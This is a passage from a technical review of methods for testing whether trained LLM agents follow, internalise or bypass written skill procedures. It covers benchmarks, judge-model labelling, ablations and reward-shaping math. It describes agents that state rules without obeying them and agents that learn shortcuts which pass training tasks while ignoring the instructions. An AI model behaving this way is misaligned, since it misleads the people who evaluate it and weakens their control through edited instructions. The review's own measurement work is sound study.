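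Training can affect whether the agent fetches a skill as well as what it does afterwards. In *SkillForge*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained agents that see a short catalogue of skills and must write a special tag to open one. The tag is part of the agent's output, so GRPO with an outcome reward trains the decision to fetch along with every other action.

A Qwen3-4B agent trained this way succeeded on 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks. A version without the explicit calls reached 77.9%, about the same as a version with no skill collection (79.3%). Agents may make better use of skills they have to ask for, but the system also uses the calls to decide which skills to revise, so removing them probably affects skill quality too.

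Yang and colleagues say that explicit calls make skill use observable. On the five levels of measurement, a call shows that the text entered the prompt, not that the agent followed it. Their system also rates each skill by how often runs succeed after the agent calls it, giving recent runs more weight. It doesn't compare these runs with runs without the skill, so a useful skill that the agent calls mainly on hard tasks will look worse than a useless one that it calls on easy tasks.

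### Scoring the steps in Skill-Use

Han and colleagues score what the agent does, separately from whether the task succeeds. Their benchmark has three measures:

- **Trigger** is 1 if the agent opened the right skill and 0 otherwise.
- **Compliance** is the weighted share of the skill's required actions that the agent carried out.
- **Boundary** is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that it respected.

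The combined score is

Skill-Use score = Trigger × (0.7 × Compliance + 0.3 × Boundary)

so a run in which the agent never opens the skill scores zero.

Compliance counts only requirements that a strong model wouldn't meet from the task prompt alone. A general requirement to limit how often people use a service would fail this test, but a requirement to set the limit per user instead of per internet address, at a particular threshold, could pass. Models from different families then look for ways to produce the same behaviour without the skill, and at least two must judge that doing so would be hard. The finished benchmark averages 4.8 such requirements per task.

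The table shows how often each model opened the right skill and its average compliance in the runs where it did.

| Model | Opened, Claude Code (%) | Compliance, Claude Code | Opened, Codex (%) | Compliance, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97 | 0.625 | 97 | 0.490 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97 | 0.606 | 84 | 0.626 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 0.638 | 88 | 0.626 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83 | 0.592 | 86 | 0.497 |
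| Qwen3.6-Max | 45 | 0.590 | 68 | 0.304 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34 | 0.576 | 71 | 0.529 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32 | 0.588 | 65 | 0.571 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32 | 0.638 | 71 | 0.599 |

The best combined score was 0.613, for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. In that harness, the models differed mostly in how often they opened the skill. GLM-5.1 opened it in only a third of runs but then followed it as closely as Claude Opus 4.8 did. In Codex, the models differed more in how closely they followed it. GPT-5.5 opened the skill equally often in both harnesses but followed it much less closely in Codex.

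Putting the whole skill in the prompt from the start mostly helped models recognise that it was relevant. When a model engaged with the skill both when it was in the prompt and when it had to be fetched, it followed the text about equally well in each case. Models overlooked skills more often when the library grew from one skill to ten, usually by opening none.

The averages also show how hard it is to exclude steps that an agent would take anyway. For the four models that opened the skill least often in Claude Code, the averages imply a compliance of about 0.37 or 0.38 in runs where the model *never opened* the skill. Those runs involved a different mix of tasks, and the skill's name and description may have hinted at some of the steps. Still, compliance of 0.6 should be compared with a baseline of perhaps 0.4, not zero.

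Boundary scores need the same caution, because an agent can respect many prohibitions simply by doing very little. Averaged over all runs, Boundary was higher than compliance for every model in both harnesses. Frequent use of skills also doesn't imply good judgement about when to use them. On 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but didn't call for it, the models with the best Skill-Use scores tended to be the most likely to use the skill anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 accounted for most of the needless use on the nine tasks where the models differed.

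Han and colleagues also paired 779 runs in which the agent opened the skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. Compared with the runs without skills, task completion was higher when the Skill-Use score was above about 0.5 and lower when it was below. They conclude that following half a procedure is worse than following none. That is plausible, but Zhang's objection applies here too. A run that goes wrong early, perhaps because a program won't install, will score badly on both compliance and completion even if the skill didn't cause the failure.

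### What the agent says and what it does

An agent can state a rule without obeying it, as the SKILL0 agent did in the lamp task. A check that looks only at the agent's reasoning can therefore record that the agent followed a rule it broke.

Han and colleagues had the same problem while building their benchmark. Early versions gave credit to models that described the required behaviour but never produced the file, and text searches counted filenames that the agent had only mentioned. The final version checks the agent's tool calls and output files wherever possible. When a fixed rule can't check a requirement, GPT-5.4 answers one yes-or-no question at a time, based on the relevant evidence.

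These judgements are fairly reliable on average but noisy for single runs. In an audit of 100 scored items, human annotators agreed with each other on 86%. When Han and colleagues had the same model score each of 83 runs three times using the same rules, a run's compliance score typically varied by about 0.12.

In some environments the tester doesn't need a judge. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites that record every action an agent completes by clicking and typing, such as opening an item or applying a filter. They use "skill" to mean a type of action, so their results don't concern written procedures, but the method would suit tests of written procedures too. ALFWorld's commands are already readable text, so a short program can check whether an agent followed the potato rule.

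### Labels assigned by a second model

When a skill gives general advice, such as handling edge cases in a program, no simple rule can detect whether the agent followed it. Cho and Park had GPT-5.5 read the task, the search query, extracts from the returned skills and the final answer, then assign one of five labels: appropriate use, misapplied, ignored, format failure, or unclear. They didn't tell GPT-5.5 whether the answer was correct or show it the answer from the run without the tool.

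The closest analysis covered 85 cases in which DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite succeeded without the tool but failed after receiving a skill. GPT-5.5 labelled the skill as ignored in 29 of DeepSeek's 45 cases and 29 of Gemini's 40. It labelled the skill as used appropriately in only six of DeepSeek's cases and four of Gemini's.

Nine people then labelled 50 of these cases without seeing GPT-5.5's labels, though their instructions revealed that every answer had failed. They agreed only weakly on the five labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.377, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The majority label matched GPT-5.5's in 22 of the 42 cases that had a majority. On the simpler question of whether the answer engaged with the skill at all, it matched in 41 of 49 cases (84%). Alpha among the people was still only 0.401 on that question, because raters who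 mostly choose "not engaged" will often agree by chance, and alpha discounts that agreement. Appropriate use was rare in both sets of labels, at about 10% of the cases.

When an agent ignores a skill and fails, the skill isn't necessarily the cause. Across all of DeepSeek's runs with a returned skill, where GPT-5.5 found no clear sign of the skill in the answer, success was 20.9 points lower than in runs without the tool. Where it found appropriate use, success was only 2.2 points lower. If the agent ignored the text, the text can't explain the larger loss. The tool itself may explain it, since empty search results also lowered success. Or the skill may have changed the answer in ways a reader can't recognise.

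The measured rate of skill use also depends on the detection method. GPT-5.5 classified 38% of DeepSeek's answers as using skills appropriately. When Cho and Park searched the answers for names or code patterns from the returned skills, they found them in only 15% to 19%. This search can miss an agent that follows a skill in its own words, and it can count ordinary code that matches a skill by accident.

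Jiang and colleagues used model-written labels on a larger scale. They collected 8,135 records of agents working on terminal and office tasks, had a model describe 240 of them freely, and merged the descriptions into twelve modes. A model then used these modes to label 528 sets of three runs on the same task. In each set, one run had no help, one had cleaned-up notes from earlier attempts, and one had a skill distilled from the same attempts. The table gives the percentage of runs in each mode.

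| Mode | No help | Notes | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success guided by a skill | 10.4 | 0.4 | 61.6 |
| Success guided by notes | 0.0 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| Success without guidance | 48.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Environment set-up failed | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Wrong output format | 7.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Background service failed | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Shell command corrupted | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Faulty algorithm | 8.3 | 11.0 | 7.4 |
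| Code checked without being run | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| Out of time | 1.7 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Skill misapplied or ignored | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Limit of ability or safety rule | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The model attributed nearly every success in the runs with a skill to that skill. But agents without any help succeeded on 59.1% of tasks, against 61.9% with a skill, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +8 points. Most of the successes with a skill would probably have happened without it. The model also classified 10.4% of the runs without any help as guided by a skill. Unlike GPT-5.5 in Cho and Park's study, it received each run's outcome and the skill along with the transcript, which may have made it more likely to credit the skill.

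A person checked how free-form descriptions had been sorted into modes and agreed with 95.8% of the assignments. This shows that the modes are clearly defined, but not whether the skill caused a success. The failure modes are more informative because they describe visible events. Set-up failures fell from 5.3% to 0.2% with a skill, which fits Jiang and colleagues' view that skills mainly help agents carry out steps reliably.

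### Comparing the steps with and without the skill

Scoring the same steps in runs without the skill is the best safeguard against counting steps the agent would have taken anyway. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* does this for every item on a task's scoring list and looks for the items with the largest differences. If an ALFWorld agent goes straight to the fridge in 90% of runs with the potato rule and 85% without it, the rule accounts for about 5 percentage points, and the 90% compliance score alone would greatly overstate the rule's effect. Chance and internalisation limit this comparison just as they limit the no-skill test.

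A tester can also compare runs more broadly, without choosing in advance which steps to look for. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) sorts each run's actions into ten types, such as reading, searching and editing, and calculates the share of each type. It then tests whether the average shares differ between paired runs with and without skills, and compares the runs' content in a similar way. Six of seven agent configurations differed significantly on at least one of these two comparisons.

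This method can detect that behaviour changed, but not that the agent followed the skill. Two of the ten action types are calling a skill and reading a file, so an agent could produce a difference just by opening the skill and then working as usual. Testers should leave out the steps that fetch the skill.

### Token probabilities and hidden states

Some 2026 work also looks for an effect of the skill inside the model. *SkillScaffold* takes a recorded attempt and calculates how probable the model finds each token of it, once with a skill in the prompt and once without. The score is the average difference:

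*d* = average over tokens of [log P(token, with skill) − log P(token, without skill)]

If *d* is positive, the skill makes the recorded behaviour more likely. A useful skill should raise the probability of successful attempts and lower that of failed ones. The training method uses the score to choose among skills and to decide whether to insert any.

The same calculation could help detect shortcuts. It needs no new rollouts and can register an effect even on tasks the agent always solves. But an average over a whole attempt can hide the step that matters. Suppose a skill raises the probability of one decisive token from 0.1 to 0.9 in an attempt of 300 tokens and changes nothing else. The log-probability of that token rises by 2.2, but *d* is only 0.007. A tester should therefore also look at the commands that the skill should affect. An irrelevant skill that mentions the same objects is a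 useful control, because a word's presence in the prompt can by itself make that word more likely in the output.

*PR-OPD* (2026) compares hidden states, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify, from the middle layers, which text a model had been given. The classifiers distinguished an attempt's own skill from no skill or unrelated text more than 88% of the time. They distinguished it from another attempt's skill 65.4% of the time for a model with three billion parameters and 79.4% for one with 1.7 billion. Features from the models' output didn't distinguish the skills in this way.

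A skill can therefore clearly affect a model's internal activity without a matching effect on its output. Similarly, the robots' internal activity revealed the newly named object while they kept going for the old one. Both papers use these comparisons to improve training, not to test whether an agent has stopped using its skills. To test that, one would have to run the comparisons on checkpoints from different stages of training and check whether any decline in the skill's influence also appears in the agent's actions.

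## What it means when removing the skill changes little

Suppose an agent succeeds on 94% of its training tasks with a skill in the prompt and on 93% without it. Zhu and colleagues would treat the one-point gain as a warning that the agent is bypassing the skill, while Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLC*, would treat it as a sign that training had worked. Both teams train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld and WebShop and calculate the gain the same way.

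### Opposite readings of the same gain

Zhu and colleagues write that a shrinking or negative gain from skills shows that an agent is bypassing them, because an agent with "necessary skills" should do better than the same agent without them. Their concern is that an agent that has stopped reading its skills can't use new ones that people add after training. Their inference holds only if the skills are necessary, and on an easy task they may not be.

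Lin and colleagues want an agent that works with no skills in its prompt. They run attempts with and without the skill in the same training update and compare the average rewards. They take a positive gap to mean that the agent still depends on the skill, and a gap near zero to mean that it has internalised the skill.

Lu and colleagues have the same aim in SKILL0. Every ten training steps, they measure the gain from each skill file on matching validation tasks and drop any file whose gain is zero or negative. Their reasons are partly practical, since a search can insert the wrong skill and the text uses tokens at every step. On WebShop, their three-billion-parameter agent used about 940 tokens of context per step with skills and 490 without. It also succeeded on three more of the 128 requests without them.

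If a skill will stay the same, absorbing it once takes less compute than processing its text at every step. The agent has to keep reading the text if people will rewrite the skill or add others. But preferring one kind of agent doesn't establish which kind training has produced.

Lin and colleagues support their reading with a proof. They define full internalisation as choosing every action with the same probability whether or not the skill is in the prompt, and they show that the gap must then be zero. But a zero gap doesn't prove full internalisation, because an agent can act differently in the two conditions and still succeed equally often. The definition is also too broad, since it includes agents that have always ignored their skills, even those that can't do the task.

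### How SLIM decides which skills to keep

Shen and colleagues avoid having to choose between these readings. Their method, SLIM, estimates only whether the agent still does better with a given skill:

contribution = success with all active skills − success with all of them except this one

SLIM audits a skill's contribution every ten training steps, on tasks for which it would insert that skill, and averages the result with earlier ones. In ALFWorld, a skill stays if its average contribution is at least 0.03. SLIM removes it if the average is below 0.001, the contribution has stayed low for three audits, and the agent has received the skill at least 30 times. A skill between the two thresholds stays until later audits give a clearer result.

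The validation data are too coarse for these thresholds. Each ALFWorld validation pass has 32 tasks, so if the agent attempts each task once, a single changed outcome moves the contribution by at least 0.031. The rule still worked much better than random choice. Final success was 87.5% with the rule, 68.8% when Shen and colleagues kept, removed and added skills at random, and 73.4% when they never removed any.

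Removing skills one at a time can hide their joint value. For example, if two skills both tell an agent to clean objects at the sink, the agent might succeed 90% of the time with both or either one, but 40% with neither. Removing either skill alone then changes nothing, while removing both lowers the success rate by 50 points. SLIM therefore measures the remaining skills again after each removal, and a tester who removes skills one at a time should do the same.

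Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a skill with no measured contribution may be absorbed, redundant or harmful, and that retiring a skill is not the same as internalising it. In a case study, however, they label a skill "closer to internalized" if the agent succeeds at least 60% of the time with it and keeps at least 85% of that success without it. Two frequently used skills met this standard, with success falling by 6.2 and 8.0 points when each was removed. An agent could also meet it by using a shortcut or another skill that gives the same advice.

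### Explanations for a small gain

Apart from chance and the ceiling on easy tasks, a small gain has at least five possible explanations:

- The model never needed the skill, because it could do the task before training.
- The agent has internalised the skill.
- The agent has learned a shortcut that works on the training tasks.
- The agent ignores the text and has learned the task by trial and error.
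- The skill helps on some tasks and does harm on others, so the effects cancel out.

Cancellation is the easiest to detect, because the tester only has to look at each kind of task separately. Lu and colleagues trained one variant of SKILL0 by withdrawing the skills over five stages. The finished agent averaged 70.3% on ALFWorld with skills and 71.1% without them, so it seemed not to need them. But the skills raised its success on cooling tasks from 58.5% to 83.9%, while lowering it by 10.3 points on two-object tasks and 5.1 points on heating tasks.

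On hard tasks, the gain can also be small because the agent fails with or without the skill. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) call this state "uncovered" in *Beyond Gain*, which studies how to identify the skills in a public collection that a given model no longer needs. Across four models, a published rule based only on the gain, applied with one task per skill, removed more than half of the uncovered skills as no longer needed, although the models still lacked the abilities those skills were meant to supply.

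Wang and colleagues instead test the model without the skill, on a task written from that skill. They trust a high score only if some other model does better on the task with the skill than without it. Nearly half of the high scores came from tasks on which no model benefited from the skill. A model that passes such a task may never have needed the skill, so its score is not evidence that it has internalised the skill.

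### Four agents with the same gain

The first four explanations can produce identical results on the training tasks. The table gives invented numbers for four imaginary agents that trained with a heating skill, an instruction to find the object, heat it in the microwave and take it to its destination.

| Measurement | Never needed the skill | Internalised it | Has a shortcut | Ignores the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
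| Training tasks, with the skill | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Training tasks, without the skill | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Untrained model, without the skill | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Largest gain during training | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Varied tasks, without the skill | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Share of runs that obey an edited rule | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Every agent has a gain of 0.01. More rollouts would measure that gain more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the agents, so the tester needs other measurements.

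Testing the untrained model without the skill shows which tasks it never needed the skill for. Shen and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, without skills or training, solved 82.9% of plain placing tasks but only 31.2% of cleaning tasks. The small gain that remained on placing tasks after SLIM training is therefore weak evidence of internalisation.

The same baseline casts doubt on whether their question-answering result shows that the trained agent fully absorbed the skills. The agent did equally well with and without them, but the skills hadn't helped before training either, when the model scored 31.5% with them and 32.3% without. The skills could still be useful, because an untrained model may be unable to use good advice.

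The baseline has to come from the same set-up as the rest of the test. Lin and colleagues say that success with skills on placing, lamp and cleaning tasks was near 80–90% from the start, with very little gap between success with and without skills. But in their main results, the untrained model without skills scores 33.4%, 21.6% and 19.3% on these tasks. Those figures don't fit a small initial gap if the prompts and tasks were the same.

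If the gain from the skill was large at some point during training, the agent once relied on the skill's text. If the gain stayed near zero while success without the skill rose, the agent probably learned the task some other way. Tracking the gain doesn't distinguish internalisation from a shortcut, because an agent can learn a routine by following the skill and then tie that routine to the wording of the training tasks.

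**Varied tasks** still follow the skill's rule but change the cues that a shortcut might depend on. If every hot potato went to the fridge in training, the tester could send some to the countertop, write "warm" instead of "hot", or change the layout of the room. The agent attempts these tasks without the skill. An agent that has internalised the rule should still heat the potato and take it where the task says, while one that learned a shortcut may take it to the fridge. The new tasks might be harder, so the tester should also run the original and new tasks on a model that didn't train on the originals.

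Adding a harmless instruction to the skill, such as stopping at the countertop on the way to the destination, tests whether the agent still acts on the text. The agent that internalised the skill scored 0.60, but it could easily have scored much lower, since an agent that has memorised a procedure has little reason to keep reading it. Had it scored 0.03, it would have differed from the agent that ignores the text mainly in how it learned the task, and that difference would hardly matter to someone who plans to revise the skill.

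A real agent may fit different columns on different kinds of task. It may have internalised the cleaning skill, have a shortcut for heating and never have needed help with placing, so the tester should apply the measurements to each kind of task separately. An agent can also fit two columns on the same task, for example if it never needed the skill and has also stopped reading it.

### Gain over time in SKILL0 and SKILLC

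In SKILL0, the gain from the skills rose and then fell as Lu and colleagues withdrew them. The gain was small early on because the model couldn't yet use the skills, and small at the end because the model could do the tasks without them. A single measurement would not show which of these explained a small gain.

After training, the three-billion-parameter agent scored 86.3% on ALFWorld with skills and 87.9% without them. Its nine-point lead over the agent trained without skills suggests that it learned something useful from training with them, which would be surprising if it had ignored them throughout.

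In SKILLC, the gap starts large, declines steadily, crosses zero in mid-training and settles slightly below it. The largest early gaps were on heating, cooling and two-object tasks, where success started below 50% even with skills. Most gaps closed by about step 100 to 120 of 180. The gap may end below zero because SKILLC gradually withdraws the skills, so a prompt that contains them becomes unfamiliar.

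Both methods reduce the gain from skills by removing skills in stages during training. SKILL0 limits the number of skill files in ALFWorld to six, then three, then none. Lin and colleagues describe their schedule as entirely data-driven, but it imposes the same limits on the number of task types that still have skills. These curves therefore don't show what would happen to an agent that kept its skills throughout training.

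Other teams got less favourable results with SKILL0. Lin and colleagues found that success with skills stayed well above success without them throughout training, with no sign that the two would converge by themselves. Shen and colleagues saw validation success drop from 92.2% to 76.6% in the interval after the last skills were removed. These results show that withdrawing a skill on schedule doesn't guarantee that the agent has absorbed it. They don't refute the original curve, because the models and formats differed, and Lu and colleagues supplied their skills as pictures.

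A memorised shortcut could produce either the SKILL0 curve or the SKILLC curve. The agent might first follow the heating skill, which raises the gain. With practice, it might learn to associate "hot potato" with a fixed series of actions that ends at the fridge. It would then succeed more often without the text, and the gain would fall, as if it had internalised the rule.

Both teams measure the gain from skills on the same kinds of task, and with the same skills, as in training. Such tasks can reveal that an agent has memorised particular rooms, but may not reveal that it depends on recurring words. Lin and colleagues say that lasting success without skills confirms that the agent has internalised task knowledge rather than merely learned to suppress skill use. This success shows that the agent can do these tasks alone, but not how far its knowledge extends beyond them.

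*SkillScaffold* measures more directly how success without skills changes during training. The researchers chose training tasks on which skills helped at an early checkpoint, then ran later checkpoints on the same tasks without skills. Success rose by 29.6 points on ALFWorld, 65.0 on ScienceWorld, 16.6 on τ²-Bench and 19.7 on WebShop, although the confidence interval for WebShop included zero. The paper attributes the gains to internalisation. But these were training tasks, so memorised solutions would also raise the scores. Choosing the tasks by their early results may also have inflated the rise.

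*PATS* (2026) uses probabilities instead of success rates. The researchers recorded 24 successful attempts by the initial model with skills in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same text became without the skills. After 50 training steps, this difference had shrunk by 38.3%, which the paper interprets as progressive internalisation, though only for the two game files in its benchmark. The difference can shrink because the text becomes more probable without the skills or less probable with them. The second change would suggest that the agent responds less to the skills, so a tester should report both probabilities.

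References to a skill in the agent's reasoning are no better as evidence. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* reports that some agents fine-tuned with the skill in the prompt still referred to it when run without it. The agent succeeded in two of the three confirmed cases.

### What results on unseen tasks add

Zhu and colleagues tested SKILL0 on kinds of task it had not trained on. On familiar kinds, with no skills in its prompt, the agent succeeded 85.1% of the time, compared with 80.5% for plain GRPO. On unseen kinds, it received new skills but completed only 21 of 53 tasks, while the GRPO agent completed 23 without any skills. An agent that does well without its old skills may therefore not benefit from new ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that full internalisation makes an agent too rigid to take in new skills.

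The evidence for rigidity is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance, and SKILL0 did slightly better than GRPO on unseen WebShop categories (35.4% against 32.3%). The low ALFWorld score also does not show that the agent had only shortcuts for the old tasks, since an agent can understand how to chill food without knowing how to examine a bowl under a lamp. Unseen tasks with unseen skills mainly test whether an agent can use new instructions, not whether it has internalised old ones.

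The question-answering experiments by Lu and colleagues come closer to testing internalisation. They trained on two sets of questions and tested on those two and five others, where the same general advice about searching should apply. Their seven-billion-parameter SKILL0 agent averaged 44.4% without skills, while AgentOCR, a similar agent trained without skills, averaged 40.1%. The whole advantage came from one new set, Bamboogle, where SKILL0 scored 66.9% and AgentOCR 36.8%. On each of the other six sets, the two agents were within 0.8 points of each other.

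If the SKILL0 agent had internalised a generally useful way of searching, it should have helped on more than one dataset. The result on Bamboogle may also be specific to this experiment. When Shen and colleagues trained SKILL0 from Qwen3-4B, it scored 32.8% there, only slightly above the 30.4% of plain GRPO.

### Whether bypassing the skill matters

Whether an agent reads its skill doesn't matter if the agent completes the task, the skill won't change, only the final result matters, and the test tasks resemble the ones the agent will face. A household that always wants its hot potatoes in the fridge loses nothing if the agent has stopped reading the rule that says so, and can delete the rule to save tokens. Bypassing a skill also helps when the skill gives bad advice.

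The reply fails when people expect to control the agent by editing its skills. An agent that has internalised the old rule may then be no better than one that has learned a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues argue that a conflict between learned habits and new text can't be fixed while the agent is running. Their evidence is mainly the SKILL0 agent that mishandled the lamp, so it is uncertain how often a better prompt would fail to fix the problem.

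The reply also fails when a procedure is required for its own sake. An office agent's skill might tell it to check that a backup exists before it deletes any files. If the backup is missing in one run out of 200, an agent that never checks still succeeds 99.5% of the time and has a 61% chance of completing 100 test runs without a failure. Rewarding only the outcome therefore does very little to teach the agent to check. Other required steps, such as recording who approved a refund, may never affect whether the task succeeds.

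For procedures like these, the tester should count how often the agent performs the required step with and without the skill. If the agent checks for a backup in 99% of runs either way, it can follow the current rule without the skill. If it checks in 5% of runs either way, it is neglecting the rule, even if it passes every task.

The third possibility is that the agent checks in 99% of runs with the skill and 5% without it. This agent depends on the skill, so the text has to stay in the prompt. But its success rate would be almost the same either way, so a rule based on success alone, such as those in SKILL0 and SLIM, could remove the skill as unnecessary.

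## Using the test during training

SKILL0 and SLIM use the gain from a skill to decide whether the skill stays in the prompt. Other methods use it to change how strongly the agent learns from each attempt. Skill0.5 does this on easy tasks, penalising the agent where the skill seems to add little. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from relying on shortcuts.

### The penalty in Skill0.5

After running an easy task with and without its skill, Zhu and colleagues convert the task's gain into a single number, called the offset here:

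offset = (task's gain − recent average gain) / batch deviation

The recent average covers the last five training steps, and the batch deviation is the standard deviation of the gains in the current batch. The method then adds the offset to the GRPO advantage of each rollout that had the skill for that task.

Suppose the agent succeeds in seven of eight attempts with the skill and seven of eight without it, so the gain is 0. If the recent average is 0.2 and the deviation is 0.15, the offset is (0 − 0.2) / 0.15 = −1.33. GRPO alone would give each success an advantage of +0.38 and the failure −2.65. The offset changes these to about −0.96 and −3.98, so training discourages all eight attempts, including the seven that succeeded.

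The table shows other cases with the same average and deviation.

| Successes with / without the skill (of 8) | Gain | Offset | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 / 7 | 0 | −1.33 | −0.96 | −3.98 |
| 8 / 8 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 | no failures |
| 7 / 5 | 0.25 | +0.33 | +0.71 | −2.31 |
| 6 / 2 | 0.50 | +2.00 | +2.58 | +0.27 |

When all eight attempts succeed, plain GRPO doesn't update the agent, but GRPO with the offset does. In the last row the offset is so large that even the failed attempts get a positive advantage.

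The penalty is relative, so some easy tasks will usually fall below the average however well the agent uses its skills. These are most likely to be tasks that the agent can also solve without the skill, because the skill has little room to improve its performance on them.

A deviation of 0.15 is about what chance alone produces with eight rollouts per arm and pass rates near 0.9. If the skill helped every task equally, the measured gains would differ only by chance, and dividing those differences by their deviation would turn them into offsets of around 1 in size, more than twice the +0.38 that a success receives in the example.

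### One offset for every rollout

All eight rollouts receive the same offset, although Zhu and colleagues describe a negative offset as penalising actions that bypass the skill. If four of the seven successes followed the potato rule and three came from habit, all seven get −0.96.

A standard result in reinforcement learning limits what such an offset can do. If a constant *c* doesn't depend on the sampled rollouts, adding it to every advantage contributes nothing to the policy gradient on average:

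average contribution = *c* × Σ P(rollout) × ∇log P(rollout) = *c* × ∇Σ P(rollout) = *c* × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible rollouts must add up to 1, so training can't make all of them less likely at once.

In the earlier example of an agent with two routes, suppose the agent follows the skill with probability *q* = 0.75. Raising *z*, the number that governs the choice, changes the log-probability of an attempt at a rate of 1 − *q* = 0.25 if the attempt followed the skill and −*q* = −0.75 if it didn't. In a typical group of eight attempts, six follow the skill and two don't, so the rates add up to 6 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = 0 and the offset has no effect. If seven attempts follow the skill, the total is +1, and an offset of −1.33 pushes the agent away from the skill. If only five do, the total is −1, and the same offset pushes the agent towards it. Over many groups these pushes cancel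 out.

In Skill0.5 the result holds only approximately, for three reasons:

- **The offset uses the same rollouts.** The gain includes the pass rate with the skill, which comes from the eight attempts that receive the offset. This adds a push towards whatever succeeds, about a third as strong as GRPO's own push in the worked example if the deviations are treated as fixed. An outcome reward already pushes the same way. The pass rate without the skill is the new information, but it comes from separate rollouts, so its contribution averages out.
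- **Success determines which tasks get an offset.** A task counts as easy only if enough attempts succeed, so groups with lucky successes are over-represented. A negative offset therefore pushes slightly against whatever made those attempts succeed. If following the skill is more reliable than the shortcut, this push is against the skill.
- **GRPO clips its updates.** Clipping cuts off some pushes and not others, so they no longer cancel exactly.

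By this analysis, any effect of the penalty on skill use is indirect. For example, negative offsets may push the agent away from whatever it did most often in a batch, which might stop it from settling into a single routine.

A simple control would be to shuffle the offsets among the easy tasks in each batch. If the agent did equally well with shuffled offsets, the benefit would not come from the information in the gains. *SkillScaffold* includes a similar control for the scores it gives candidate skills. Shuffling these scores among the candidates lowered success on ALFWorld from 94.8% to 82.8%, so the scores in that method carry useful information.

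### Results with and without the penalty

Skill0.5 also has a procedure for hard tasks. When all eight attempts at a task fail, the agent tries eight more times with the general skills added to its prompt. Training then teaches it to reproduce the successful attempts token by token without them in the prompt, a technique called *distillation*. Zhu and colleagues removed the penalty and the distillation in turn and tested the resulting agents on ALFWorld. The task counts are calculated from their percentages.

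| Version | Trained kinds of task (87 tasks) | Unseen kinds of task (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and distillation | 93.1% (81) | 58.5% (31) |
| Distillation only | 89.6% (78) | 52.8% (28) |
| Penalty only | 85.1% (74) | 50.9% (27) |

With the penalty added, distillation had three more successes on each set. For the unseen tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +25 points, so the penalty may help, hurt or make no difference.

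Zhu and colleagues argue that the penalty-only version scores low because an agent that lacks basic competence fails with or without its skills, which leaves little gain to measure. That may be true early in training, but the finished agent solved 85.1% of tasks of the trained kinds, against 80.5% for an agent trained with plain GRPO and no skills. The comparison also lacks a fourth version with the same task-specific skills in its prompt but neither the penalty nor the distillation, so one can't tell whether the penalty has any effect by itself.

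To find out whether the penalty made the agent use its skills more, someone would have to run the no-skill test on versions of the agent trained with and without the penalty.

The penalty also adds a lot of computation. If ten of the 16 tasks in a batch are easy, the agent needs 80 rollouts on top of the usual 128.

### Credit for the words that name a skill

*SkillGate* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test of a signal shared by a whole group. The agent, a nine-billion-parameter model, sees the names and descriptions of 16 skills and decides which files to open. One skill is right for the task, five are misleading and ten come from a public library. The researchers trained five versions of the same model for 100 steps each, changing only where they assigned the credit for choosing a skill.

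| Where the credit goes | Task success (%) | Opened the right skill (%) | Opened a misleading skill (%) | Skills opened per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (outcome reward only) | 42.1 | 54.3 | 69.6 | 1.88 |
| All rollouts of the task equally | 41.8 | 33.6 | 47.5 | 1.23 |
| The whole rollout | 41.8 | 47.9 | 55.4 | 1.33 |
| The name of the right skill, when first opened | 45.0 | 80.0 | 32.5 | 1.26 |
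| The name of the right skill, if the agent opened no other | 50.0 | 83.9 | 21.8 | 1.11 |

The second row resembles the Skill0.5 offset. Li and colleagues note that a shift shared by every rollout in a group cancels out within the group, so it can't identify which rollout chose well. Success didn't improve, but the agent opened fewer skills of both kinds, so a shared signal can change behaviour without teaching the agent what to choose. The experiment is only indirect evidence about Skill0.5, because it has one training run per version and concerns choosing a skill, not following it.

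The last row is SkillGate itself. Opening a skill earns a reward of 1 if it is the right skill and the only one the agent opens in that rollout, and 0 otherwise. The method then subtracts the average reward over all the skills opened in the group. If eight rollouts open one skill each and three choose correctly, the correct choices get +0.625 and the others get −0.375. This credit applies only to the tokens that spell the skill's name, while the outcome advantage applies to the tokens outside the call that opens the file.

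Li and colleagues separated the two because an outcome reward is a poor way to train the choice of skill. In 12,800 rollouts from the outcome-only version, the tokens naming a skill typically made up 0.14% of a rollout's weight in training. In nearly 40% of the rollouts that opened the right skill, those tokens got a negative advantage because the rollout did worse than others in its group.

On a larger evaluation of 385 trials, SkillGate succeeded in 53.2% and the outcome-only version in 47.0%. The method needs training tasks for which someone knows the right skill. It also rewards the agent for opening the right skill file whether or not it follows the instructions, so an agent that opens the file and then acts out of habit still gets full credit for its choice.

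### Rewarding success without the skill

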